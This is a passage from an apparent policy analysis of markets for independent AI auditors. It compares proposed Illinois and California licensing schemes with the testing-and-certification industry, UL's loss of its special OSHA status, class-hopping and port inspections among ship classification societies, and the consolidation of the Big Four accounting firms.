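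Licensing keeps out the weakest firms, but it can also leave the regulator with few auditors. Suppose ten developers each need two audits a year, as under the federal draft. With five licensed IVOs, each performs four audits, and if the regulator suspends one, the other four must each take on one more. With only two IVOs, suspending one doubles the other's work from ten audits to twenty. Developers could then miss their legal deadlines, so both firms would know that the regulator would hesitate to suspend either of them.

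The pool of clients is also small, because few companies meet Illinois's thresholds for both training scale and revenue. If ten companies qualified and three auditors shared them four, three and three, the HHI by number of clients would be 3,400, far above the level that American competition authorities call highly concentrated. If ten auditors had one client each, the index would fall to 1,000, but every auditor would depend on a single developer for all its income from this work. A law that covers so few companies cannot easily support many auditors that can each afford to lose a client.

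Timing favours firms that already exist. Those that win contracts under the accord in December 2026 will have a year of experience to cite as proof of "demonstrated competence" when the Illinois duty begins. They could also help to define the qualifications that later entrants need, because the Californian agency must consider standards and practices developed by AI auditors when it writes its criteria. The Illinois duty begins the day California's criteria are due, so Illinois developers may have to choose their first auditors before any IVO exists.

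Different rules in different states would also help large firms, because applying in each state costs a firm roughly the same whether it has two clients or two hundred. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the California committee that Ohio was considering its own IVO scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme. SB 813 reduces large firms' advantage by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere.

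### The objection that the profession does not exist

Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, objected to AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" and lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The groups have an interest in this conclusion because their members include companies that an audit duty would affect. But the shortage is real, since Brundage and colleagues also judge present capacity too small.

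An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required annual independent audits, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. Several other Californian bills lost similar provisions. The Assembly committee attributed these removals to the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards and with what accountability.

The committee's diagnosis suggests building the framework first, as California has tried to do. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that the lack of testing requirements and of standards for testers becomes harder to defend as AI grows more capable. TechNet also opposed SB 813, arguing this time that a Californian framework would add to a patchwork of state rules. That objection has some force, but it supports a national framework. It doesn't justify waiting for a profession to develop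 unaided, because few people have reason to train as auditors if no one is required to buy audits.

Illinois has answered the objection by allowing about 18 months between signature and the first audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use this time for a trial audit. Such trials would also give auditors practice and reveal which parts of the Act they cannot yet check. Anthropic's proposal for federal law, which the committee quotes, would allow only six months after enactment. But it would also have the government explore licensing, help new evaluators get started, and provide or arrange pooled funding so that they need not depend on any one developer. The funding would address the shortage of money, though experienced staff would take longer to find.

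If qualified evaluators are still scarce in 2028, an EU signatory that cannot find one can proceed without one, but has to treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty. An Illinois developer still has to retain an auditor, so less capable firms will probably perform some of the audits.

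## The inspection and certification industry: SGS, Bureau Veritas and UL

Firms in the testing, inspection and certification (TIC) industry charge a fee to make independent checks of goods, such as cargoes, boilers and toasters, and of sites and management systems. The largest have tens of thousands of staff and long experience of regulated work, so they are obvious candidates for the audits that Illinois will require and the White House accord promises. The industry also shows how testing markets can develop over a century or more. It includes thousands of small laboratories, but UL dominated electrical safety testing in the United States for decades.

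### From ports and boilers to global groups

Most of the large firms began in the nineteenth century, when insurers and merchants faced risks they could not easily check. Bureau Veritas started in Antwerp in 1828 by informing marine insurers about the condition of ships, and it still classifies ships. SGS began in 1878 by inspecting grain shipments at the French port of Rouen. TÜV SÜD grew out of an association in Mannheim that inspected steam boilers, according to *Top 10 largest Testing, Inspection and Certification companies globally* (Drazdou, 2026). Underwriters Laboratories (UL) opened in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to start a fire.

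Insurers lose money when ships sink or buildings burn, so they have good reason to want inspectors to find faults. Manufacturers now usually pay for product certification, and they mainly need the certificate.

Some firms then built national networks around routine inspections. DEKRA, which began in Berlin in 1925 as a motorists' association, carries out more than 30 million vehicle inspections a year. TÜV SÜD still earns about half its revenue in Germany.

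More recently, the large groups have grown by buying smaller ones. Eurofins had one laboratory in Nantes in 1987 and now has more than 900 sites in over 60 countries. Géraldine Picaud, the chief executive of SGS, said in 2024 that "in a fragmented growth market, the winners are those who aggregate" and that the company wanted to average one acquisition a month (Bloomberg Law, *SGS Targets Growth with One Acquisition Per Month, New CEO Says*, 2024).

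### Why large firms buy small laboratories

A laboratory has high fixed costs. Suppose a chamber for testing electronic equipment costs €2 million a year to run, however much the laboratory uses it. That is €5,000 per test at 400 tests a year, but only €2,500 at 800. A group that owns two laboratories with half-used chambers can close one chamber and move its tests to the other.

Official approvals are a second reason to buy existing laboratories. A regulator or accreditation body often recognises a particular site for particular tests, so a firm cannot open a new building and immediately start certifying. MET Laboratories, for example, won American recognition for its Baltimore testing site but needed separate approval before it could move any of that work to its offices in Burlington or Pittsburgh. A firm that buys an established laboratory gets equipment, trained staff and often a recognised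 site, although the regulator may review the change of owner.

Multinational clients also favour groups with a wide network, even if a local specialist would do a better test in any one country. A manufacturer that sells the same charger in forty countries would rather deal with one supplier than find a laboratory in each.

Investors may also value a laboratory's profits more highly inside a large group. UL Solutions, the commercial company that now does UL's testing, agreed in April 2026 to buy a laboratory business from Eurofins for €575 million. Eurofins (2026) expected the business to have revenue of more than €180 million in 2026 and profitability close to its own group average. If the business's margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation is the 20% that Drazdou reports for Eurofins, UL Solutions would be paying about 16 times annual earnings. The stock market valued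 UL Solutions at 25.6 times earnings in May. At that multiple, the acquired earnings would be worth about €920 million, before any cost savings.

Private equity firms can make a similar calculation when they combine specialist laboratories into a group. I Squared Capital and TDR Capital bought Applus+, a large Spanish group, in 2024, and private equity also backs smaller groups such as Socotec, Normec and Phenna. Drazdou's firm advises on mergers, so it has an interest in saying the market is full of attractive targets, but the completed deals are documented.

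### How concentrated the industry is

Despite the industry's many acquisitions, no firm holds even 5% of the market on the broadest definition. Drazdou puts the world market at more than €200 billion and finds that the ten largest companies together have less than a quarter of it.

That total includes work that governments and companies do themselves. Bureau Veritas estimates this at 60%, which leaves about €80 billion for independent firms. The table shows shares of both the total and the independent market, using Drazdou's revenue figures and an assumed exchange rate of $1.17 per euro.

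| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of all testing | Share of outsourced testing | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | 8.8 | 3.7% | 9.4% | Listed |
| Eurofins | 8.6 | 3.7% | 9.2% | Listed, family-controlled |
| Bureau Veritas | 7.8 | 3.4% | 8.4% | Listed |
| DEKRA | 5.0 | 2.2% | 5.4% | Association |
| Intertek | 4.6 | 2.0% | 4.9% | Listed, sale agreed |
| TÜV SÜD | 4.0 | 1.7% | 4.3% | Mainly a foundation |
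| TÜV Rheinland | 3.2 | 1.4% | 3.4% | Association |
| UL Solutions | 3.1 | 1.3% | 3.3% | Listed, non-profit majority holder |
| Applus+ | 2.4 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Private equity |
| ALS | 2.1 | 0.9% | 2.3% | Listed |

The top four companies have about 13% of all testing but 32% of outsourced testing, and the top ten have 21% and 53%, respectively. *SGS, Bureau Veritas end merger talks* (Hill, 2025) cites a Reuters estimate that the four largest held between 20% and 25%, which falls between the two top-four shares. All these shares are approximate because the size of the market is a rough estimate.

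Even for outsourced work, the HHI is only about 350, well below the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. The pace of acquisitions is a poor guide to concentration because the targets are small and the market is growing. If SGS bought twelve laboratories a year with revenue of $10 million each, it would take almost eight years to gain one percentage point of today's outsourced market. Drazdou expects the market to grow by 4% to 5% a year, while SGS's latest reported growth was 2.2%. Currency movements affect that figure, but it is not evidence that SGS is taking over the industry.

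A global average hides the niches in which clients buy. ALS leads the world in commercial chemical analysis for mining companies, and thousands of food laboratories are of little use to a mine that needs its ore tested. UL held at least 80% of the American market for certifying the electrical safety of appliances and similar equipment in 1995, and well over 90% of the market for components, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995). Either share alone puts a market far above that threshold.

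A large firm with many clients should depend less on any one of them. An AI audit worth $2 million would be about 0.02% of SGS's revenue, so the group could easily afford to lose the client. A local manager with a sales target might still be reluctant to lose the contract. Size and diversification also don't guarantee rigour; TÜV Rheinland, for example, certified a French manufacturer of defective breast implants.

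### The failed merger and later deals

SGS and Bureau Veritas, two of the industry's largest companies, announced on January 15, 2025, that they were discussing a combination, which press reports valued at $30 billion to $33 billion. Twelve days later, they said the talks had ended without agreement. Bureau Veritas (2025) said it still had "a strong belief in the value of consolidation" in the sector.

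SGS and Bureau Veritas were of similar size, so neither could simply absorb the other, and analysts had also worried about overlaps between their businesses. The Maritime Executive's *Bureau Veritas and SGS End Merger Talks Without a Deal* (2025) quotes the analyst Jean-Philippe Bertschy, who thought this was probably their third or fourth attempt to merge. After the talks ended, Bureau Veritas shares fell by as much as 3%, while SGS shares rose by nearly 5%.

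On current revenues, the merged company would have had about 18% of outsourced testing worldwide. The merger would have raised the HHI by about 160 points to just over 500, which would not trigger the American presumption that a merger harms competition. Competition authorities would still have had reason to look at individual services and countries, where the two firms might have been each other's main rival.

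The largest deal since then is the sale of Intertek to EQT, a private equity firm. In June 2026, Intertek's board accepted an offer that valued the company's shares at about £9.3 billion. EQT's *Recommended Final Cash Offer* put the cash price at 59% above the share price before EQT's first approach. Shareholders approved the sale in August with 98.72% of the vote, according to Intertek's *Results of Court Meeting and General Meeting*, and it should be completed by the end of March 2027. The European Commission cleared it on December 2 under its simplified procedure because the companies' combined market position would be limited, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdog approves major assurance sector deal under simplified merger review* (2026).

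The Intertek sale barely affects concentration, but it could make testing less rigorous. A buyer that pays such a premium needs higher profits, which could come from growth, better use of laboratories or shorter tests. Shorter tests, unlike higher prices, may go unnoticed for years. Intertek already reported a margin of 21.8% before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, compared with 11.2% at DEKRA and 13.2% at TÜV Rheinland, which belong to associations. Drazdou attributes the lower German margins partly to expensive vehicle-inspection sites and partly to a preference for reinvesting, so the margins are not evidence that German tests are more thorough.

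Other groups have been buying and selling businesses to specialise. Eurofins completed the sale of its electrical laboratories to UL Solutions at the start of October 2026. It also announced that it had bought the North American life-sciences testing business of Element Materials Technology, another testing group (Eurofins (2026)). Such trades can reduce the number of independent suppliers in a niche while leaving global market shares almost unchanged.

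### How UL lost its special status

The laboratories that UL Solutions bought from Eurofins trade as MET Labs, the name of the Baltimore company that spent more than twenty years trying to compete with UL on equal terms. Official documents support the main points of In Compliance Magazine's account of that dispute, though the account is sympathetic to MET and its founder, Leonard Frier.

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. OSHA soon required employers to use certain equipment only if an independent laboratory had approved it. Its rules named UL and Factory Mutual, an organisation with similar roots in insurance. Some rules accepted other "nationally recognized" laboratories in principle, but laboratories had no working procedure for obtaining recognition. OSHA issued a procedure in 1973 but never put it into effect. MET, another laboratory, still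 applied for recognition in May 1974.

The Federal Trade Commission complained in 1976 and 1977 that OSHA was keeping competent laboratories out. OSHA promised to act both times but did not. MET sued in 1982, and in a 1983 settlement OSHA agreed to remove the two laboratories' names from its rules and create a workable procedure. In 1984 OSHA conceded that its rules had produced a duopoly, and possibly a monopoly for equipment that only one of the two laboratories tested. It then missed its own deadline for new rules. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge gave OSHA 120 days to issue them.

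OSHA's final rule, issued in the Federal Register (1988) on April 12, deleted the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set up a programme of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs). Neither organisation had opposed the deletion. UL's representative told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." A Factory Mutual representative said that many other laboratories were qualified to do the work.

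A laboratory must meet four requirements to become an NRTL. It must be able to carry out the tests, check that products coming off the production line still match the sample it tested, be independent of manufacturers and employers, and have fair procedures for producing findings and handling complaints. A laboratory can apply for a narrow range of products. OSHA gave the example of a laboratory recognised only for safety cans, which hold flammable liquids. Allowing narrow applications lowered the cost of entry, because a specialist did not need to match UL's whole range.

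MET received its recognition in May 1989, fifteen years after it first applied, and its certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992. But the new rule gave UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years and exempted them from the requirements that applied to everyone else. MET could use only a few dozen listed safety standards at one site. When a standard changed, MET had to apply to OSHA and wait months or years for approval, whereas UL could adopt the new version at once. Courts had held that manufacturers should use the latest standards, so MET feared the delay would send its clients back to UL.

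In July 1993, days before the temporary recognition was due to end, OSHA announced that the recognition might continue indefinitely. MET sued for a third time. During the case, it emerged that OSHA's lead auditor thought some of UL's programmes might go beyond what OSHA's rules allowed. Under these programmes, manufacturers did part of the testing and UL reviewed the results.

By then, UL's certificates covered so much American equipment that withdrawing its recognition was hardly possible. OSHA instead published a new interpretation of the rule in March 1995, about a month after the court ordered it to finish its review. The interpretation let laboratories accept manufacturers' test data under certain conditions, as long as the laboratory made the final decision. OSHA recognised UL that June. The change applied to every NRTL, so it gave MET equal treatment, and there was no proof that UL's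 programmes had endangered anyone. But OSHA had adapted its requirements to fit the dominant laboratory.

### What competition did to rigour

The number of NRTLs grew steadily after the market opened, from more than ten in 1995 to 15 in 2008. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) gives a figure of 19 for January 2020. These counts are a poor guide to market share because several NRTLs are small or specialised.

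Manufacturers gained from the change. In Compliance Magazine reported that by 1995 they could compare quotations, prices had fallen and certification took much less time. Price and speed are the aspects of a test that a client can observe. A client cannot tell from speed alone whether a faster test is better organised or leaves something out.

Very little evidence shows whether tests became more or less rigorous. The most detailed public discussion came when the European Commission and an American trade association asked OSHA to let manufacturers declare their own products safe. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008) reviewed figures both sides had submitted a few years earlier. The American Council of Independent Laboratories reported that half of the computer and office equipment its members received failed at first submission, and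 half of those failures involved major safety and health problems. UL also reported a first-time failure rate of about 50%.

If these figures were right, laboratories were finding many faults before products went on sale. But the council represents laboratories, and neither it nor UL explained its method well enough for OSHA to rely on the figures. The computer industry's own figure, a defect rate of 0.2%, could not show that independent approval was unnecessary, because the equipment it covered was already subject to that approval when used in American workplaces.

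After a second round of comments, OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) concluded that nobody had provided valid statistics on the safety of self-declaration. OSHA kept independent testing because it judged that system's design more likely to protect workers. Even valid statistics would have compared independent testing with self-declaration, without showing whether competition between laboratories had changed their rigour. To learn that, a researcher would need failure or accident rates from before and after 1988, or would have to send products with known faults to several laboratories.

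Some features of the NRTL programme probably limit the harm that competition could do. Rival laboratories generally test against published standards, so a manufacturer cannot switch laboratories to get easier requirements, although it can still look for a more lenient engineer. Laboratories normally visit each factory two to four times a year after certification. OSHA recognises a laboratory for five years at a time and charges it for applications and audits. OSHA (2024) says it "attempts" to audit each laboratory every year, which suggests that it does not always succeed.

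OSHA can also withdraw a laboratory's recognition. It did so to Applied Research Laboratories in February 2008, as ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported, and 15 recognized laboratories remained that October. Manufacturers could use another laboratory, which was much less true when OSHA was deciding what to do about UL in 1995. The clearest benefit of opening the market may therefore be that OSHA could enforce its rules against a laboratory without halting certification.

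### UL as a business and a source of standards

UL was a non-profit for most of its history. It moved its testing work into a for-profit company in 2012, and that company, now UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. UL Standards & Engagement, a separate non-profit, writes UL's safety standards and is the majority shareholder in UL Solutions.

The two organisations remain financially linked. In November 2026, UL Solutions agreed to buy back $130 million of its shares from UL Standards & Engagement, according to secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026). The money can pay for standards work that few others would fund. But UL Standards & Engagement's shareholding also means that it gains when UL Solutions becomes more valuable, so it has a financial reason to favour standards that require more testing, or methods in which UL Solutions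 has a head start.

OSHA's rules partly guard against this. A standard normally has to come from a process that considers the views of industry, experts, users, consumers and public authorities, among others. A laboratory that wants to use any other standard needs OSHA's approval. In 1988, OSHA noted that a laboratory using a standard it had written might have to check in the field whether the standard worked.

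Competing laboratories use UL standards too. Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs), for example, tested computer equipment against UL 60950, the American version of an international standard. A shared standard keeps laboratories from easing the requirements to win clients, but if it omits a hazard, hiring a second laboratory to apply it will not help much.

The separation is currently weaker for AI products. UL Solutions wrote the requirements in UL 3115 and also issued the first certificates under them. This may be unavoidable in a new field, because the people who know how to test are the obvious candidates to write the first requirements. But a rival certifier would start at a disadvantage, as MET did when it had to wait for permission to use standards that UL was already applying.

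### What these firms sell for AI

The large TIC firms' AI services mostly extend what they already do. UL Solutions certifies specific products, such as the Qcells energy management system. BSI, DNV and SGS certify companies' management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. DNV, a Norwegian group that also classifies ships, has published a recommended practice for assuring industrial systems that contain AI. German TÜV companies jointly own TÜV AI.Lab, which works to turn the EU AI Act's requirements into tests that inspectors can carry out.

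These services do not include testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. None of the five TIC firms is publicly known to have done such testing, though one could have, since developers do not always name their outside testers.

In 1988 OSHA distinguished "ordinary" from "experimental" testing, which helps to explain the gap. Testing is ordinary when a laboratory applies a published standard to a familiar product, and experimental when the product is new or the standards do not fit it. Experimental testing depends more on engineering judgement, and OSHA warned that a laboratory qualified for ordinary testing might not be able to do it. Certifying management systems is ordinary work in this sense, whereas looking for deception in a new model is experimental.

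Large testing groups usually acquire such skills by buying a company that has them. That would be harder in frontier testing, because METR and several other leading evaluators are non-profits without shareholders who could sell. A TIC firm could still buy a commercial start-up such as Irregular or hire researchers one at a time, and it could afford to do so. In November 2026, UL Solutions agreed to pay $350 million, roughly four times the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute, for Worldly, which makes software for monitoring supply chains.

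## Ship classification societies

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and checks ships against them for a fee. The shipyard usually pays during construction and the owner pays afterwards, so this is a client-pays model. Shipping has had longer than most industries to learn what goes wrong with this model. It now has rules against switching societies to escape repairs, and government inspectors publish results for each society.

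### What a class certificate covers

A classification society approves a ship's design, surveys the ship during construction and keeps surveying it throughout its working life, normally briefly every year and thoroughly every five years. The *Annual Review 2024* (2025) of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) describes the main aim as ensuring the strength of the hull and the reliability of essential systems such as propulsion and steering. A ship that passes is "in class", a status it needs in practice to get insurance and trade freely.

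Societies also work for governments. Each ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which must enforce international safety conventions on board. Many flag states have few inspectors and authorise societies to survey ships and issue certificates on their behalf. The same surveyor may therefore check a ship against both the society's rules and the state's, and the owner pays for both checks.

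According to IACS, a class certificate confirms only that a ship complied with the society's rules at the time of the survey. It does not guarantee that the ship is safe or seaworthy. Between surveys, the owner must maintain the ship and report any defect that could affect its class. An owner that wants to postpone a repair has a reason not to report the defect, so the society may not learn of it until the next survey.

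### Four large societies and a fringe

IACS has twelve members, and more than 50 other societies are outside it. In 2024 its members classed 57,283 of the world's 73,148 ocean-going merchant ships, or 78% of ships and 94% of gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Ships outside IACS are on average about a quarter of the size of those inside.

The table shows IACS figures for each member by deadweight, the weight that a ship can carry.

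| Society | Deadweight (million tonnes) | Share of members' total | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassNK (Japan) | 441.7 | 18.6% | 7,930 |
| American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) | 427.3 | 18.0% | 8,468 |
| Lloyd's Register (UK) | 383.9 | 16.2% | 7,624 |
| DNV (Norway) | 370.3 | 15.6% | 7,914 |
| China Classification Society | 250.2 | 10.5% | 5,702 |
| Bureau Veritas (France) | 215.7 | 9.1% | 10,487 |
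| Korean Register | 126.9 | 5.3% | 2,130 |
| RINA (Italy) | 100.8 | 4.2% | 5,215 |
| Indian Register of Shipping | 39.1 | 1.6% | 1,312 |
| Polish Register of Shipping | 14.4 | 0.6% | 505 |
| Croatian Register of Shipping | 3.4 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Türk Loydu (Türkiye) | 1.1 | under 0.1% | 142 |

Some ships are classed by two societies, and each society counts them in full, so the members' figures add up to more than the world fleet. If this double counting affects all members about equally, the four largest class roughly 64% of the world's deadweight and the HHI is about 1,240. That HHI is more than three times the figure for outsourced testing in general, but below the American threshold for high concentration.

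The largest classification society has changed several times. ClassNK had 21% of the world's classed fleet and was the largest society by deadweight, according to Maritime Professional's *ClassNK is World's Largest Classification Society* (2015). Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2020* (2020) ranked DNV GL first by gross tonnage. ABS had overtaken it by the time of Lloyd's List's *Top 10 classification societies 2025* (2025), and reported a fleet of 312 million gross tons at the end of that year.

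Det Norske Veritas and Germanischer Lloyd merged in 2013 to form DNV GL, which later shortened its name to DNV. The merger removed one large independent society without giving the new group a lasting lead. Societies compete for the contract on each new ship, and an owner can move an existing ship to another society. This competition restrains prices, but it also lets owners switch societies when a surveyor demands repairs.

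### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It was 24 years old and had moved from Bureau Veritas to RINA the year before. A RINA surveyor had noted corrosion a few weeks before the accident but let the ship keep trading, with closer checks due in January.

The *Erika* was registered in Malta, which maintained that its register had done everything in its power to ensure the ship was properly regulated, according to MarineLink's *Malta One Of Five Flags Responsible For Half U.K. Ship Detentions* (2000). A flag state that has delegated its surveys can sincerely say this while knowing little about the condition of the ship's steel.

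In 2008 a French court convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence, along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, which had chartered it. The court found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas, was classed by ABS, which completed an annual survey of the ship in May 2002. That November, the ship suffered hull damage in a storm off north-west Spain. The Spanish authorities ordered it away from the coast, and six days later it broke in two and sank. It spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil.

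Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion and lost. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had acted recklessly. The court did not decide whether the surveys were good. If a coastal state has to prove recklessness, a society is unlikely to be held liable to it for ordinary carelessness.

RINA and ABS were both members of IACS, so membership did not prevent these disasters. But two accidents among thousands of ships are poor evidence of how often surveyors miss serious faults. The accidents also had other causes, including the age of the ships and, for the *Prestige*, the decision to send it out to sea.

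### Changing society to avoid repairs

Suppose a society tells an owner to replace corroded steel at a cost of $3 million, on a ship that the owner plans to scrap in two years. Switching to another society might cost $100,000. The owner comes out ahead if the new surveyor misses the corrosion or allows two more years for the repair, and the new society gains a client. This is a form of opinion shopping that people in shipping call class-hopping.

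In *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff (2011) looked for this behaviour in six years of port inspection records covering 7,500 ships. They used a bivariate probit model, which jointly estimates a ship's chances of changing flag and of changing society, allowing for unmeasured features of the ship or its owner that affect both decisions.

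Ships were more likely to change flag and society if they were in relatively poor condition or had done so before. This is consistent with owners shopping for leniency, but there are other explanations. Old ships in poor condition are often sold, and the buyer may prefer the society it already uses. A strict society may also have expelled the ship.

Cariou and Wolff considered another motive for switching societies. Port authorities consider a ship's flag and society when choosing which ships to inspect, so an owner may switch societies to be inspected less often. Such an owner would want a society with a good record, so some class-hopping may take bad ships to reputable societies, which then have to find the faults themselves.

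IACS has had its own rules on transfers between societies since the 1990s and tightened them after the *Erika*. These rules require the new society to obtain the ship's survey record from the old one. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) imposes a similar legal duty on the societies it recognises. The old society must hand over the ship's complete history, including overdue surveys and repairs. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has completed the overdue work to the old society's specification.

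An owner can still switch societies for a better price or faster service, but can no longer avoid an overdue repair by switching. The rule covers only faults that the first society recorded, and a repair that is not yet overdue need not delay the transfer. The rule also cannot bind a society that does not need EU recognition. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer's former auditor to give its unresolved findings to the next auditor. Evaluators' contracts commonly include confidentiality terms, which would need an exception to allow this.

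### Port inspectors as an outside check

Under port state control, countries may inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and detain those with serious defects until the owner fixes them. The inspectors work for the port's government, so they do not depend on the owner for their next job. Authorities in each region coordinate inspections and share results under agreements such as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), which covers European countries and Canada, and the Tokyo MoU in the Asia-Pacific region. Tokyo MoU members carried out 32,054 inspections in 2024, according to the *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2024*.

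The authorities also use these inspections to score the societies. Published lists show whether ships classed by a particular society are known for frequent deficiencies, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking*, a German government page. In 2012, the Paris authorities added a list focused on the role of societies, Laursen (2012) reported in *Flag and Class*.

Ships classed by a society with a poor score attract more inspections, and each inspection can delay a voyage. An owner with a well-kept ship therefore has a reason to choose a stricter society over a cheaper one.

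Detentions seem to be a reasonable measure of danger. TradeWinds cites 2018 research by the Nordic Association of Marine Insurers on ships under 10,000 gross tons. Total losses were seven to nine times higher among ships that port inspectors had detained in the previous three years than among the rest. The defects inspectors found may not explain the whole difference, because poorly maintained ships may also be operated recklessly.

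It is harder to tell how much of a ship's condition is due to its society. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, analysed 26,515 inspections and found that, among the factors contributing to detention, the ship's age accounted for 40% and the organisation that surveyed it for 31%. The 31% reflects both the quality of a society's surveys and the kind of owner the society attracts.

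Port inspections may also improve ships directly. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by the same three researchers, uses Swedish records of 874 repeated inspections from 1996 to 2001. Reported deficiencies fell by 63% between one inspection and the next. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship with an unusually bad result will often do better next time whatever its owner does.

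Scoring societies this way requires many inspections. Suppose port inspectors detain 1% of a good society's ships for faults its surveyors should have caught, and 2% of a poor society's. After 5,000 inspections of each, the expected totals are 50 and 100, which is a clear difference. After 60 inspections of each, the poor society has a 30% chance of having no such detentions (0.98⁶⁰), and the good one has a 55% chance. An AI evaluator with a handful of clients would be even harder to score, unless someone re-tested many models or planted faults for the evaluator to find.

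Maritime Professional's *Paris tackles fraudulent certificates* reports that the Paris authorities acknowledge the limits of port control for ships that deliberately avoid their ports. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reports detention rates in the region of 4.25% in 2022, 3.81% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024. It also describes a growing number of ships that fly a country's flag without its permission.

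Strict societies can increase the number of ships outside the system. The Indian Register has removed 235 ships from class since 2023, mostly oil tankers, because of Western sanctions, according to MarineLink's *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions* (2026). That is equal to about 18% of the ships it classed in 2024. Removal makes it harder for a ship to get insurance and enter ports, but an owner that accepts those difficulties can keep operating the ship, classed by a weaker society or by none.

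### The competition case against IACS

IACS sets minimum technical requirements that its members must put into their own rules, so they can't compete for owners by going below the minimum, though each may be stricter. IACS also advises the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that regulates shipping. It submitted 12 documents to one session of the organization's safety committee in 2024, a fifth of all the papers proposing action. Standard terms for cargo insurance also favour ships classed by an IACS member, so a society excluded from IACS can lose clients even if its surveys are good.

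In June 2009 the European Commission (2009) said publicly that it was concerned IACS might have kept other societies out of its technical working groups and denied them the background documents to its rules. A society without those documents would know what a rule required but not why, which would make the rule harder to apply to an unusual ship. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2009), issued in October, adds the concern that IACS might have prevented societies from joining. IACS had always maintained that cooperation among its members served safety, according to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009).

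The case ended without a finding that IACS had broken the law. IACS offered changes, and in October the Commission made them legally binding. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* sets them out in detail:

- IACS would judge applicants by published criteria, including independence from shipowners and shipbuilders, and an independent board would hear appeals.
- Societies outside IACS could join its working groups with the same access to information as members, if they paid their own staff and a fair share of the running costs.
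- IACS would publish its technical resolutions and the reasoning behind them, and any society could copy the resolutions into its own rules free of charge.
- Outside certification bodies would take over the audits of members' quality systems from auditors whom IACS employed.

An applicant for IACS membership still needs its own complete set of rules in English, extensive experience of new construction and enough research staff for the size of its fleet. A new member must contribute staff to IACS's technical work for up to three years before it can vote. These conditions exclude societies that merely sell certificates, but also competent specialists that survey only one kind of ship.

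The Indian Register became a full member in 2010, the Croatian and Polish registers followed in 2011, and Türk Loydu joined later. Together these four account for about 2.4% of the members' deadweight. The case seems to have opened membership to small societies without much effect on the large ones' market share.

The new audits have a familiar weakness, because each society chooses the certification body that audits it. IACS has since helped set up the International Quality Assessment Review Body, which reviews those audits and includes representatives of flag states, industry and the European Commission. Flag states may use its published statements as evidence that a society has an effective quality system. But port inspections are better evidence of rigour, because they examine ships rather than procedures.

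Opening the working groups did not remove the risk of a shared blind spot, a fault that several testers all miss for the same reason. Every IACS member applies the same structural rules to new oil tankers and bulk carriers. IACS credits these rules, along with better surveys and coatings, for a "dramatic improvement in casualty statistics", though double hulls for tankers became standard over roughly the same period.

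IACS is now revising the wave loads in those rules, which determine how strong a hull must be, using data it describes as more scientific and better validated. After the industry raised concerns, IACS allowed more time for comments, and it expects the changes to take effect in July 2029. IACS has not suggested that existing ships are unsafe. But if the old figures were too low for some sea conditions, every member approved designs using the same wrong figures.

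## Company audits and the Big Four

Company auditing is more concentrated than ship classification. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit almost all of the largest companies. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The law requires companies with publicly traded shares to buy this opinion, and each company pays its own auditor.

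Company auditors are better able than AI evaluators to obtain confidential information. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and found that all of them give the auditor some way to obtain such information. If a company refuses to hand over documents, its auditor can withhold an opinion, which causes serious trouble for a listed company.

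### From eight firms to four

The world had eight large accounting firms in the mid-1980s. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study the US Congress ordered from its audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office), traces how they became four. In 1989 Ernst & Whinney merged with Arthur Young, and Deloitte Haskins & Sells merged with Touche Ross. Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand merged in 1998. Ernst & Young and KPMG also planned to merge, but withdrew after American and European competition authorities began examining the deal.

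Partners told GAO that their clients had expanded abroad and wanted auditors with offices in the same countries. Merging was the quickest way to fill gaps in where the firms had offices. It also let partners pool their capital to pay for computers and training, since a partnership cannot sell shares to the public. Testing groups buy laboratories for similar reasons, but the accountants merged with their largest rivals.

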